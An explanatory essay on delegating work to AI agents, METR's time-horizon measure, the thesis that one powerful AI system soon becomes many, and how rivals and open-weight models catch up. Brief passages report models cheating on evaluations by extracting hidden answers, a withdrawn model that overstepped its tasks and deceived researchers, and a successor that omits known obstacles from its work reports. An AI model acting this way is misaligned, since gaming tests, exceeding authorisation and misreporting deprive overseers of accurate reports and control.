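# How AI delegation spreads and why many similar systems result

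## What it means to delegate work to an AI system

Delegating work to an AI system means giving it a task to carry out, rather than asking it for advice. Most people first used modern AI as a chatbot, which answers typed questions. Developers now also sell agents, AI systems that take several steps with tools to complete a delegated task. The user describes the task, and the agent searches the web, reads files, runs programs and returns a finished product.

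Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, organised a long survey of research on catastrophic risk around the delegation of work to AI systems. They describe delegation from the human side, as people who want something done giving responsibility for it to one or more AI systems. This wording lets them discuss who is accountable for a result without first settling whether a machine has a point of view of its own.

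### Advice and delegation

Suppose a marketing manager at a firm that makes bicycle lights needs a report on three competitors by Friday. She asks a chatbot what the report should contain and gets an outline. She finds a rival's price list, pastes it in and asks for a summary. She asks how to lay out a comparison, builds the spreadsheet, notices a missing figure and looks for it. She has done the work herself, with the chatbot's help at several points.

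With an agent, she writes one paragraph naming the competitors, the period and the format, and gives the agent access to the web and a folder of sales data. The agent opens about forty web pages, copies prices into a spreadsheet, runs a calculation, searches again for a missing figure, then drafts and saves the report. She reads it when it is finished.

The two reports might be identical, but the manager gets to decide at different points. In the chat, every answer goes through her before it has any effect. When she delegates, the system has already made dozens of small choices (such as which page to trust, or whether a discounted price counts as the list price) by the time she sees the first line, and to check them she has to go back over work she did not do.

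*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction in a study of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. It describes Codex use as production rather than consultation, but acknowledges that the distinction is blurry. In the week before June 11, 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns called on at least one external tool, but so did 21.9% of turns in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. A chatbot can use a tool to look up a train time without taking over anyone's work, so tool use is only a rough sign of delegation. How long the system works is another rough sign. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) contrasts short, self-contained chatbot exchanges with agents that run for minutes or hours.

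### What counts as one system

An agent has two main parts, a base model and a harness. The base model is the trained model that the agent runs on, which by itself takes in text or images and produces text. The harness, which some researchers call a "scaffold", is the software around the base model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. When the model's output calls for a web search, the harness runs the search, feeds the result back to the model and repeats the cycle until the task is finished or a limit stops it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the Berkeley nonprofit METR publishes its tests of AI models, lists Codex and Claude Code, a similar product from the developer Anthropic, among the scaffolds that METR's staff choose between.

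The harness can greatly affect how well a model performs. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, designed to measure how efficiently an AI system picks up new skills. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the benchmark's neutral harness, while the same base model scored 99.9% in a specialised harness that rival developers cannot use. A statement that "the model can do X" is therefore usually about a model in a particular harness.

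An instance is one running copy of a system. When METR tests a model, it starts six independent runs of each task, for a total of roughly a thousand instances. A deployment is a system put to use in a particular setting, with its own instructions, permissions and users. The firm's agent with access to the sales folder is one deployment; a law office may run the same base model in another deployment, with access to its case files.

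These distinctions explain why the question "how many AI systems are there?" has several correct answers. Suppose a developer trains one base model, a thousand companies build products on it, and a billion people use those products, with ten million copies running on a given afternoon. We would count one system if we counted base models, a thousand if we counted products, and ten million if we counted instances. Real releases are structured this way, though the numbers may differ. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes it both as part of OpenAI's own product and as a model that outside developers pay for by the unit of text.

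The right way to count AI systems depends on the question. A flaw in the trained model is present in all thousand products built on it, so for that purpose they count as one system. A careless permission setting may affect a single product, so each product counts separately. If the concern is how agents interact in a market, the relevant count is the number of running instances.

### Who delegates, and to how many

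Critch and Krueger sort delegation by the number of humans and the number of AI systems involved, naming the humans first. Their definitions are abstract, so the examples below are illustrations.

| Case | Humans | AI systems | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One | One | The manager gives one agent the competitor report |
| Single/multi | One | Several | She gives prices to one agent, customer reviews to a second and company filings to a third |
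| Multi/single | Several | One | Two firms in a joint venture share one agent that schedules production, and each wants its own factory kept busy |
| Multi/multi | Several | Several | A retailer's purchasing agent bargains with the sales agents of several suppliers |

"One human" here may be an institution, if it is organised and united enough to be modelled as one person. The bicycle-light firm counts as one human as long as its departments agree on what the report is for. If sales wants a flattering comparison and finance wants an honest one, the same agent has arguably moved from the first case to the third. Critch and Krueger leave it as an open research question when an institution should count as one stakeholder.

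It is also hard to say what counts as one AI system. Critch and Krueger define an AI system as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate. Under this definition, three agents working on one report can count as three systems or as one composite system, and Critch and Krueger allow that both views may be useful. The question already matters in practice. Johnston and colleagues find that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week.

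Critch and Krueger argue that successful delegation depends on three human abilities in all four cases. Comprehension is the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do. The manager, for example, needs to know before she starts the agent that it tends to take a company's press releases at face value. Instruction is the ability to convey what the system should do. Here, she needs to tell the agent which competitors and dates to cover, and that it must not email anyone. Control is the ability to keep or regain command when comprehension and instruction have failed, for instance by stopping the run or cutting off the agent's access to the firm's files.

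Critch and Krueger treat switching off a system as a special kind of instruction, because its purpose is to override whatever came through the ordinary channels. They add that few present-day machines resist being switched off by their owners, but that some, such as the internet, have no owner.

### When a delegation capability is new

A new delegation capability exists when a person can hand over a kind of task they previously had to do by hand or supervise step by step, and get back a result good enough that checking it takes less effort than doing the task. A better base model can make this possible, as can a better harness or a lower price, but a new model does not automatically do so.

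A capability therefore often has no exact start date. OpenAI first released Codex in April 2025, in a limited form that users ran from the command line. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT remained the default tool even for its own staff through August of that year, and that Codex took over only as stronger models and new product features arrived.

The best-known attempt to put a number on this progress is METR's time horizon, which METR staff proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs for it, at which METR predicts that an AI agent will succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures. Writing t for the human time and h for the horizon, such a curve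 on the logarithm of task length has the form

p(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half, whatever β is. If β were 1, the agent would reach 80% only on tasks a quarter as long as h, so that a forty-hour horizon at 50% would be a ten-hour horizon at 80%.

The horizon has grown from seconds to days. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's measurements as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The newest measurements are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal,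 2026), citing The Information, puts the horizon of recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at tasks that take a person about a working week, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and rounded, but they would still mean a marked speed-up. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days, or about seven months. The horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year at that pace, compared with tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

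METR attaches several warnings to the measure. The horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can run unattended, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a new hire or a contractor, and an experienced employee would often need less time. The task suite used for readings up to the spring of 2026 draws mainly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR called values above 16 hours unreliable on that suite, and lower values are also very noisy. Lee notes that the interval around the 12-hour reading ran from 5 to 66 hours.

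A 50% horizon describes an agent's average success across tasks of a given length, and its success rate on individual tasks can be very different. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent running on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and gave mixed results on the rest. This makes the agent more useful than the 50% figure suggests, provided the person delegating can learn which tasks fall in which group.

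It can also be hard to tell whether an AI system has succeeded at a task. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, it detected more cheating than for any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. According to METR (2026), the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how staff counted such runs.

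Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the benchmark shows almost nothing about ordinary work. He cites METR's own list of differences, which includes that software scores every task, few tasks have penalties for mistakes, and none involves dealing with other agents. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a measure that requires only 50% success cannot show reliability. METR has responded to part of this criticism with its November update, which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. In one of the new tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

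Data from real work suggest that the critics are right that the horizon is shorter than benchmarks imply, but too dismissive of its growth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of its own research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those in the four-to-eight-hour range, up from 13%. The October figures put the task length at which agents succeed half the time at a few hours, perhaps a tenth of the working week reported for METR's suite, although the tasks and the ways of judging success are not strictly comparable. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads the OpenAI data as evidence that the gap between benchmark extrapolations and real work is widening. Agents can take on longer real tasks each quarter and still fall further behind those extrapolations. The competitor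 report, which has no answer key and depends on what the manager knows about her market, is closer to OpenAI's messy tasks than to METR's clean ones.

### Replication and adoption

The "diffusion" of a delegation capability covers both replication and adoption. Replication is other developers reproducing a capability that one developer has shown. Adoption is people or firms starting to use it, and the depth of adoption is how much work they delegate. A developer that sells its agent to another thousand firms increases adoption and the number of instances, but this isn't replication because no other developer has reproduced the capability.

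Building AI agents and adopting them involve different obstacles, so the two need not proceed at the same pace. A rival developer needs computing power, data and skilled researchers, and it may need a comparable harness as well as a comparable model. A firm that wants to use an agent instead needs, according to Johnston and colleagues, access to the relevant files and systems, managers who expect staff to delegate, workers with the right skills, and a way to review the agent's work. They cite sharp differences in use between groups that can all get Codex. Nearly every OpenAI employee used it each week, while over a four-week period 17.3% of users with organisational accounts and fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts used it. If model capability alone decided adoption, they point out, use should be similar wherever the same model is available.

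Either process can therefore outpace the other. Several developers may match a capability within months while most offices work as before, or a single product may reach millions of people before anyone builds a rival. Critch and Krueger's multiplicity thesis is that incentives for more stakeholders "and/or" more systems will appear soon after one person can effectively delegate to one powerful system.

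## The claim that one useful system soon becomes many

Critch and Krueger state the multiplicity thesis cautiously. Once methods exist for one human stakeholder to "effectively delegate to a single powerful AI system", they write, "incentives will likely exist" soon afterwards for additional stakeholders to acquire and share control of the system, and/or for its creators or other institutions to replicate its capabilities.

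The thesis was partly a criticism of earlier research on catastrophic risk from AI, most of which had considered one person and one system. Critch and Krueger agree that it is still difficult in many domains to get a machine to do what even one person wants. But they worry that social and economic forces can turn this single/single case into a multi/multi one, with many people and many systems, and that the earlier research may not prepare us well for it.

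### Four pathways from one to many

Suppose a small developer has built the only agent that can write the bicycle-light firm's competitor report. Outsiders, including governments, will want to own the agent or share control of it, and the more it can do, the more they will want this. In June 2026, according to iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*, Anthropic withdrew its most capable models worldwide after a US export control order. The US government had a say in who could use models it had not built.

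The creators may also fall out with each other. Critch and Krueger suggest that partners may never have discussed what to do with a powerful system, because they weren't confident of building one or didn't know how it would work. Once they succeed, more depends on that decision, and a team that acted as one stakeholder splits into several. Disagreement can also create new developers. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI's direction.

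Companies can also make money by selling copies of a system. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 to a limited set of organisations, but promised in *GPT-6 Astra* to offer it within days to all paying ChatGPT subscribers and to outside developers. Critch and Krueger count such copies towards a multiplicity of systems, although this is adoption rather than replication.

Finally, rival research groups will see what the agent can do and try to build their own. Critch and Krueger mention intellectual as well as economic motives, so a group may try even if the profit is doubtful.

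### What has to be true for the copies to exist

An incentive to build something does not guarantee that anyone succeeds. Many governments have had reasons to want nuclear weapons since 1945, and only nine have them today. Critch and Krueger claim neither that replication will succeed nor that the resulting systems will be alike. The stronger conclusion, that many similar systems will in fact exist, needs at least four premises:

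1. Other developers can observe the capability.
2. Having it is worth more to them than copying it costs.
3. They are able to copy it.
4. Nobody can exclude them.

Even if all four hold, "similar" means only that the systems can do the same tasks. Two agents may both write a good competitor report on most days and still make entirely different mistakes.

Claude Mythos Preview is a useful test of these premises. Anthropic introduced it in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

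Restricting access to Mythos Preview did not hide what it could do. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, reported in April that it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, as the Institute recalls in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026). Rivals could learn from the report that the task was possible, but not how Anthropic had trained a model to do it. Rivals can therefore easily find out what a system can do if its developer sells it or submits it for testing, but this is much harder if the developer only uses the system internally and never mentions it.

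The commercial value is also clear, at least for the first few developers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream. But each new seller reduces what the next one can earn. In November, Anthropic charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (tokens are the units of text that models process) for its newest top models, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* gives the same prices for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a cut of 20% from its predecessor. This would be expected if buyers can easily switch between the two, and it makes copying less attractive for a tenth developer than for a second.

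Mythos Preview had a close rival within weeks. By May 7, security tests suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at finding and exploiting bugs, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). In June, a specialised version of GPT-5.5 scored 85.6% on the CyberGym benchmark, against 83.8% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

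OpenAI probably could not have built such a model from scratch in a month, so it must have done most of the work before Anthropic showed its own. The episode is therefore weak evidence for copying but better evidence for multiplicity, because developers working on the same problems in parallel can arrive at the same capability without observing each other. Developers with fewer resources are not far behind. The AI Security Institute estimates that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

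The claim assumes that developers can't stop others from copying a useful system, and this is the premise they are working hardest to make false. One way to copy a model is distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* reports that the public Fable 5 refuses prompts related to distillation and gives deliberately worse answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI. Anthropic claims that the protections used in its successor, Fable 5.2, cut the data that distillers collected by 90% to 99%, according to Help Net Security. During training, Anthropic also held back Fable 5.2's gains in some AI research skills, such as improving the design of language models.

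These measures hinder a rival that depends on access to Claude, but they do little against one with its own chips, data and researchers. A government could go further, as the export control order suggests. But taking one company's product off the market doesn't stop its competitors from building the same thing, so a government that wanted to stop all copying would have to restrict every capable developer, including those abroad.

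### The systems that developers held back in 2026

Three decisions by developers in 2026 look like counterexamples to the stronger conclusion, because a company that declines to release a system has apparently kept that system from becoming many.

Mythos Preview went to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted*. Anthropic initially judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a wider release. Less than three months later, it released a public version, Fable 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same model with different limits on use. Programs called classifiers flag dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*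 reports that more than 95% of sessions are unaffected.

Anthropic has kept this arrangement through two updates but loosened it. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous version. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, and enterprise customers outside the verification programme can use it through Anthropic's code-scanning product, according to Help Net Security. On November 30 Anthropic opened it to verified security teams in the US public sector (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). Almost eight months after the first restricted release, a model of this class is on general sale and the list of organisations with fuller access is still growing.

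OpenAI restricted certain functions of GPT-6 Astra and sold the rest. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The public version reviews and patches code but refuses to write working demonstrations of an attack, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A small group of testers, including the US government, got the full set of functions first.

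Access has since widened among approved users. On November 5, OpenAI introduced a specialised model in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which it offers through Daybreak, its programme for defenders. *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) reports that when GPT-6.2 Astra followed later that month, OpenAI added further filters for the public and said it was working to expand Daybreak.

A restriction of this kind works only as well as its filters. With their safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. So the capability is already in the base models that millions of people can use. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into disallowed cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of monitoring are meant to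 catch what gets through.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the hardest of the three cases because OpenAI withheld the whole model. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was expected to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, however, it went beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers. OpenAI confirmed the decision and gave no new date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done.

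About seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's new model for the hardest projects. Honest reporting was still a problem. OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the new models as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra kept one model off the market but delayed the next release in the series by only weeks.

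None of these developers kept its best capabilities to itself permanently. But these are only the cases that became public, so they would not include a developer that secretly kept a system for its own use.

### Could one developer stay alone?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument that one system might remain the only one. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The holder could use this advantage to form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

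Bostrom thinks much depends on how fast AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish before any other has begun, but if it takes decades, rivals have time to catch up. A leader could also widen its lead by using its system to help improve the next one, and would then have good reason to keep the system internal.

If progress speeds up, a rival that stays the same number of months behind the leader falls further behind in ability. When ability doubles every D months and the rival is L months behind, the leader's ability is 2^(L/D) times the rival's. At the 196-day doubling time METR measured in January, a rival six months behind has a time horizon a little over half as long as the leader's. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the rival's time horizon is less than a third as long.

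The events of 2026 do not yet look like Bostrom's scenario. A decisive advantage requires a growing lead, but Anthropic led in cybersecurity in April and OpenAI had drawn level or moved slightly ahead by June. A developer that keeps its best system internal also gives up revenue that could pay for the next one. However, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, so the feedback Bostrom had in mind may be getting stronger.

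A singleton would not refute the multiplicity thesis as Critch and Krueger wrote it. Everyone else would still have an incentive, probably a stronger one than before, to share control of the system or copy it. But the further conclusion that many systems will result would fail, because the leader could stop others from copying it.

Scale economies could also keep the number of developers small, in a less dramatic way. Suppose a capability can earn $60 billion in total before development costs, developers share this equally, and each must spend $10 billion to build it. Six developers can cover their costs, but with a seventh, each would earn less than $9 billion. Price competition would reduce the total, and with it the number of developers. If development costs rise as fast as the market, a seventh developer would lose money however large the market becomes.

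This objection gives a reason to expect few base models, but not few systems in use. Six developers can supply thousands of products and millions of instances, and their customers are all stakeholders. Followers may also spend less than the leader did because they know what works, so more developers could afford to follow.

Critch and Krueger never say how long "soon" is. In their sentence, the word applies to the incentives, which can appear on the day of an announcement. How long another developer takes to match the capability is a separate question, and a prediction about it can't be shown wrong unless it sets a time limit. A sensible standard is whether that time is shorter than the time people need to prepare. OpenAI warns in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that defenders have less and less time as these capabilities spread.

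### Three views on preparing for many systems

Critch and Krueger set out three views on how much this should worry us. Their main concern is "prepotent" AI, meaning AI that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that humans could not stop.

On the optimistic view, people who each have nearly prepotent AI systems that do what they want will be able to coordinate by non-technical means. They could agree never to build a prepotent system, or make sure that any such system is safe. The main precedent is the Montreal Protocol against CFCs, industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Countries signed it in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Critch and Krueger also cite the engineers who agreed on the internet's basic protocols without any formal hierarchy.

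Fourteen years was quick for a treaty, but OpenAI came close to matching Mythos Preview in about a month. The Montreal analogy is also weaker because countries could agree to give up CFCs when industry could replace them with other chemicals, whereas a firm that gives up a capable agent may have no equivalent.

On the pessimistic view, people would struggle to coordinate without technical solutions prepared in advance. Critch and Krueger point to the First World War, when military leaders had not worked out how to fight with the industrial weapons they had, and to the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, which involved competing trading algorithms. They also ask readers to imagine that, ten years from now, half of all humans can suddenly think a thousand times faster than today.

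A fast thinker would get through a 40-hour week of thought in under two and a half minutes, and a government's 30-day public consultation would feel to them like 82 years. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that the change might be very good for science, technology and diplomacy. But if polluting industries sped up most, they could wreck the environment before anyone responded. Rapid political change could also tempt many groups to seize power by force.

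The thought experiment is useful because everyone in it thinks perfectly well, and the danger comes from what they do to one another and to everyone else. Similarly, an AI system may do exactly what its user wants and still contribute to a disaster. Critch went further on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, describing such harms, from many competing AI systems and stakeholders, as the most likely source of existential risk.

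However, the analogy overstates how suddenly the change happens. Firms must buy a new AI agent, connect it to their files and learn to trust it, so half of humanity does not acquire one overnight. A developer can also withdraw a model, whereas nobody could withdraw a faster brain. Staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step, makes use of these differences.

Critch and Krueger take a precautionary position without trying to settle which view is right. They argue, as a value judgement rather than a forecast, that it is wise to work out in technical detail what problems multi/multi delegation might bring, and what could solve them, before the world becomes unstable enough to need the solutions. If the optimists are right, some research will have been unnecessary. The research also carries risks, and Critch and Krueger warn that none of the directions they propose is guaranteed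 to help, especially if people deploy the results carelessly or too early.

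## How other developers reproduce a new capability

The time people have to prepare for many systems depends partly on how fast other developers can reproduce what the first developer built. An agent's harness is much easier to copy than its base model. A few programmers can write a harness in hours or weeks and pay to run it on someone else's base model. Matching the base model usually takes months. A developer can shorten the work by starting from open weights, distilling a rival's model, using published methods, hiring people who know the unpublished ones, or waiting for training to get cheaper.

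### Rebuilding the harness

OpenAI's Deep Research agent, launched on February 2, 2025 (*Introducing deep research*, 2025), could have drafted much of the bicycle-light firm's competitor report. It searches the web in many steps, reads files the user supplies, and writes and runs small programs to analyse data, according to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025).

Within days, a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, gave itself 24 hours to build an open version of Deep Research. Its agent could browse and search web pages, download and edit files, and run calculations. On GAIA, a set of questions that require an assistant to look things up and reason over several steps, the agent scored 55%, compared with 67% for Deep Research. It therefore failed about a third more questions than the original, although Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's powerful 'Deep Research'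 upgrade got an open source replica* reported that it had already matched it.

The copy also ran on o1, an OpenAI model. Deep Research itself used an early version of o3, a newer model that OpenAI had optimised for web browsing. Because the two agents differed in both harness and base model, we can't tell from the GAIA scores how much of the gap came from each. The team had reproduced the harness in a day, but not the model. Users gained another product, but OpenAI still earned money whenever it ran on o1. Because the harness was open, anyone could later connect it to a different model.

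An open agent of this kind that ran on its developer's own model took longer to appear. The Chinese technology company Alibaba released Tongyi DeepResearch in September 2025, more than seven months after OpenAI's launch. McConnon reports in *Deep research on a dime* that its developers claim it is faster and cheaper than comparable agents. Seven months is only a rough guide to how long such a model takes to develop, since we don't know when Alibaba started. Google had also launched an agent called Deep Research before OpenAI did, in December 2024, so some of the apparent copying was parallel development.

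### OpenClaw and its variants

OpenClaw, by contrast, spread as a single harness that many developers ran on different base models. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published it in November 2025 as Clawdbot. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and sends the work to the base model the user chooses. Users can extend it with add-ons from a public registry.

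Clawdbot became popular in late January 2026, the same week that Steinberger renamed it twice. He first renamed it after Anthropic objected that the name sounded too much like "Claude". By the end of the month, more than 100,000 people had starred the project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A star is a bookmark, so this shows interest rather than use. Estimates of the number of users conflict, probably because people can install the software without registering.

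Large companies had their own variants by the end of March. Tencent's QClaw let people give instructions through WeChat, its messaging app. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offered ArkClaw, which runs in the cloud and needs no installation. Zhipu, a Beijing developer now called Z.ai, simplified installation with AutoClaw. Nvidia's NemoClaw added security controls. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, had a version too.

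These companies moved quickly because Steinberger had published the code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. Most also had something to sell alongside it. An agent uses far more tokens than a chatbot, so a company that rents out models or servers can profit from giving the harness away.

In March, Chinese authorities restricted OpenClaw on office computers in government agencies and state-owned firms, citing security risks. Chinese companies still built variants for other users.

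### Starting from open weights

A developer that wants control over the base model, but can't afford to train one, can download an open-weight model and adapt it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further for a short time on examples of the task. A law firm's supplier might fine-tune a general model on contracts and then attach its own harness. The developer needs suitable examples and enough hardware to run the model, but not the much greater computing power used to train the original.

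*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that users can host an open-weight model privately, and the original developer can't change it or take it away. But the developer also can't monitor its use or restore safeguards that someone has removed. In AISI's own tests, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but this was barely an obstacle because staff just tried again a few times.

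Open models can also be hard to run. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and a configuration from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, uses 64 or more AI chips to serve the model. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla describes the model as open but not runnable by most people who have the weights. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below.

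Most users will therefore rent the larger open models from a hosting company, which can still be cheap. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28.

### How far open-weight models trail

An open-weight model's lag is the time since a closed model first performed as well. This lag matters because once the weights are public, any other developer can use the capability without having to reproduce it.

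Several groups measured the lag in 2026, including the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and later published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI lists newer results in *Open-weight models*, and the most recent figures are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

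| Who measured it | Open-weight model | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | The best on each day since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 6 months overall, 4 on cyber tasks |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short cyber tasks, almost 7 on long ones |
| Mozilla, September (via Tom's Hardware) | A trend across open models | 4.4 months |
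| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months on cyber tasks |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December 3 |
| Raschka, December | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |

Some of the differences come from how people define "catching up". Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated the scores. An open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. The average lag is four months by this generous standard, and six if the best estimate of the open model's score has to be higher than the closed model's.

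Raschka instead used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each model, he counted the days between the release of its weights and the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. By this method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. A model's lag is shortest at release. A month later, Kimi K3.1 Pro still matched nothing newer than Claude Fable 5.1, so its lag had grown to 93 days. Unlike Raschka's release-day figures, Epoch AI's daily average includes the growing lag between releases.

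The choice of benchmark can affect the measured lag even more. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched models about two months older, while CAISI found that it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months older. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance and included some that were not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained on those questions or tuned its model to them.

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from the scoring of school exams. It treats each model i as a student with ability θᵢ and each task j as a question with difficulty δⱼ, and estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures:

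p(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model has an even chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro would complete half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

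GLM-5.2's scores show how much public benchmarks can overstate a follower's progress. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, it scored 75%, only 6 points below GPT-5.5. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating programs between programming languages, it scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Epoch AI acknowledges that its own estimate has the same weakness, because developers of open models plausibly tune them more heavily to public benchmarks.

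AISI's figures avoid some of this problem because AISI wrote its own tests. It gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short cybersecurity tasks, and GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. It also tested the models on simulated networks, including one with a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on that network as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks and can't tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap on its tests may be slightly smaller.

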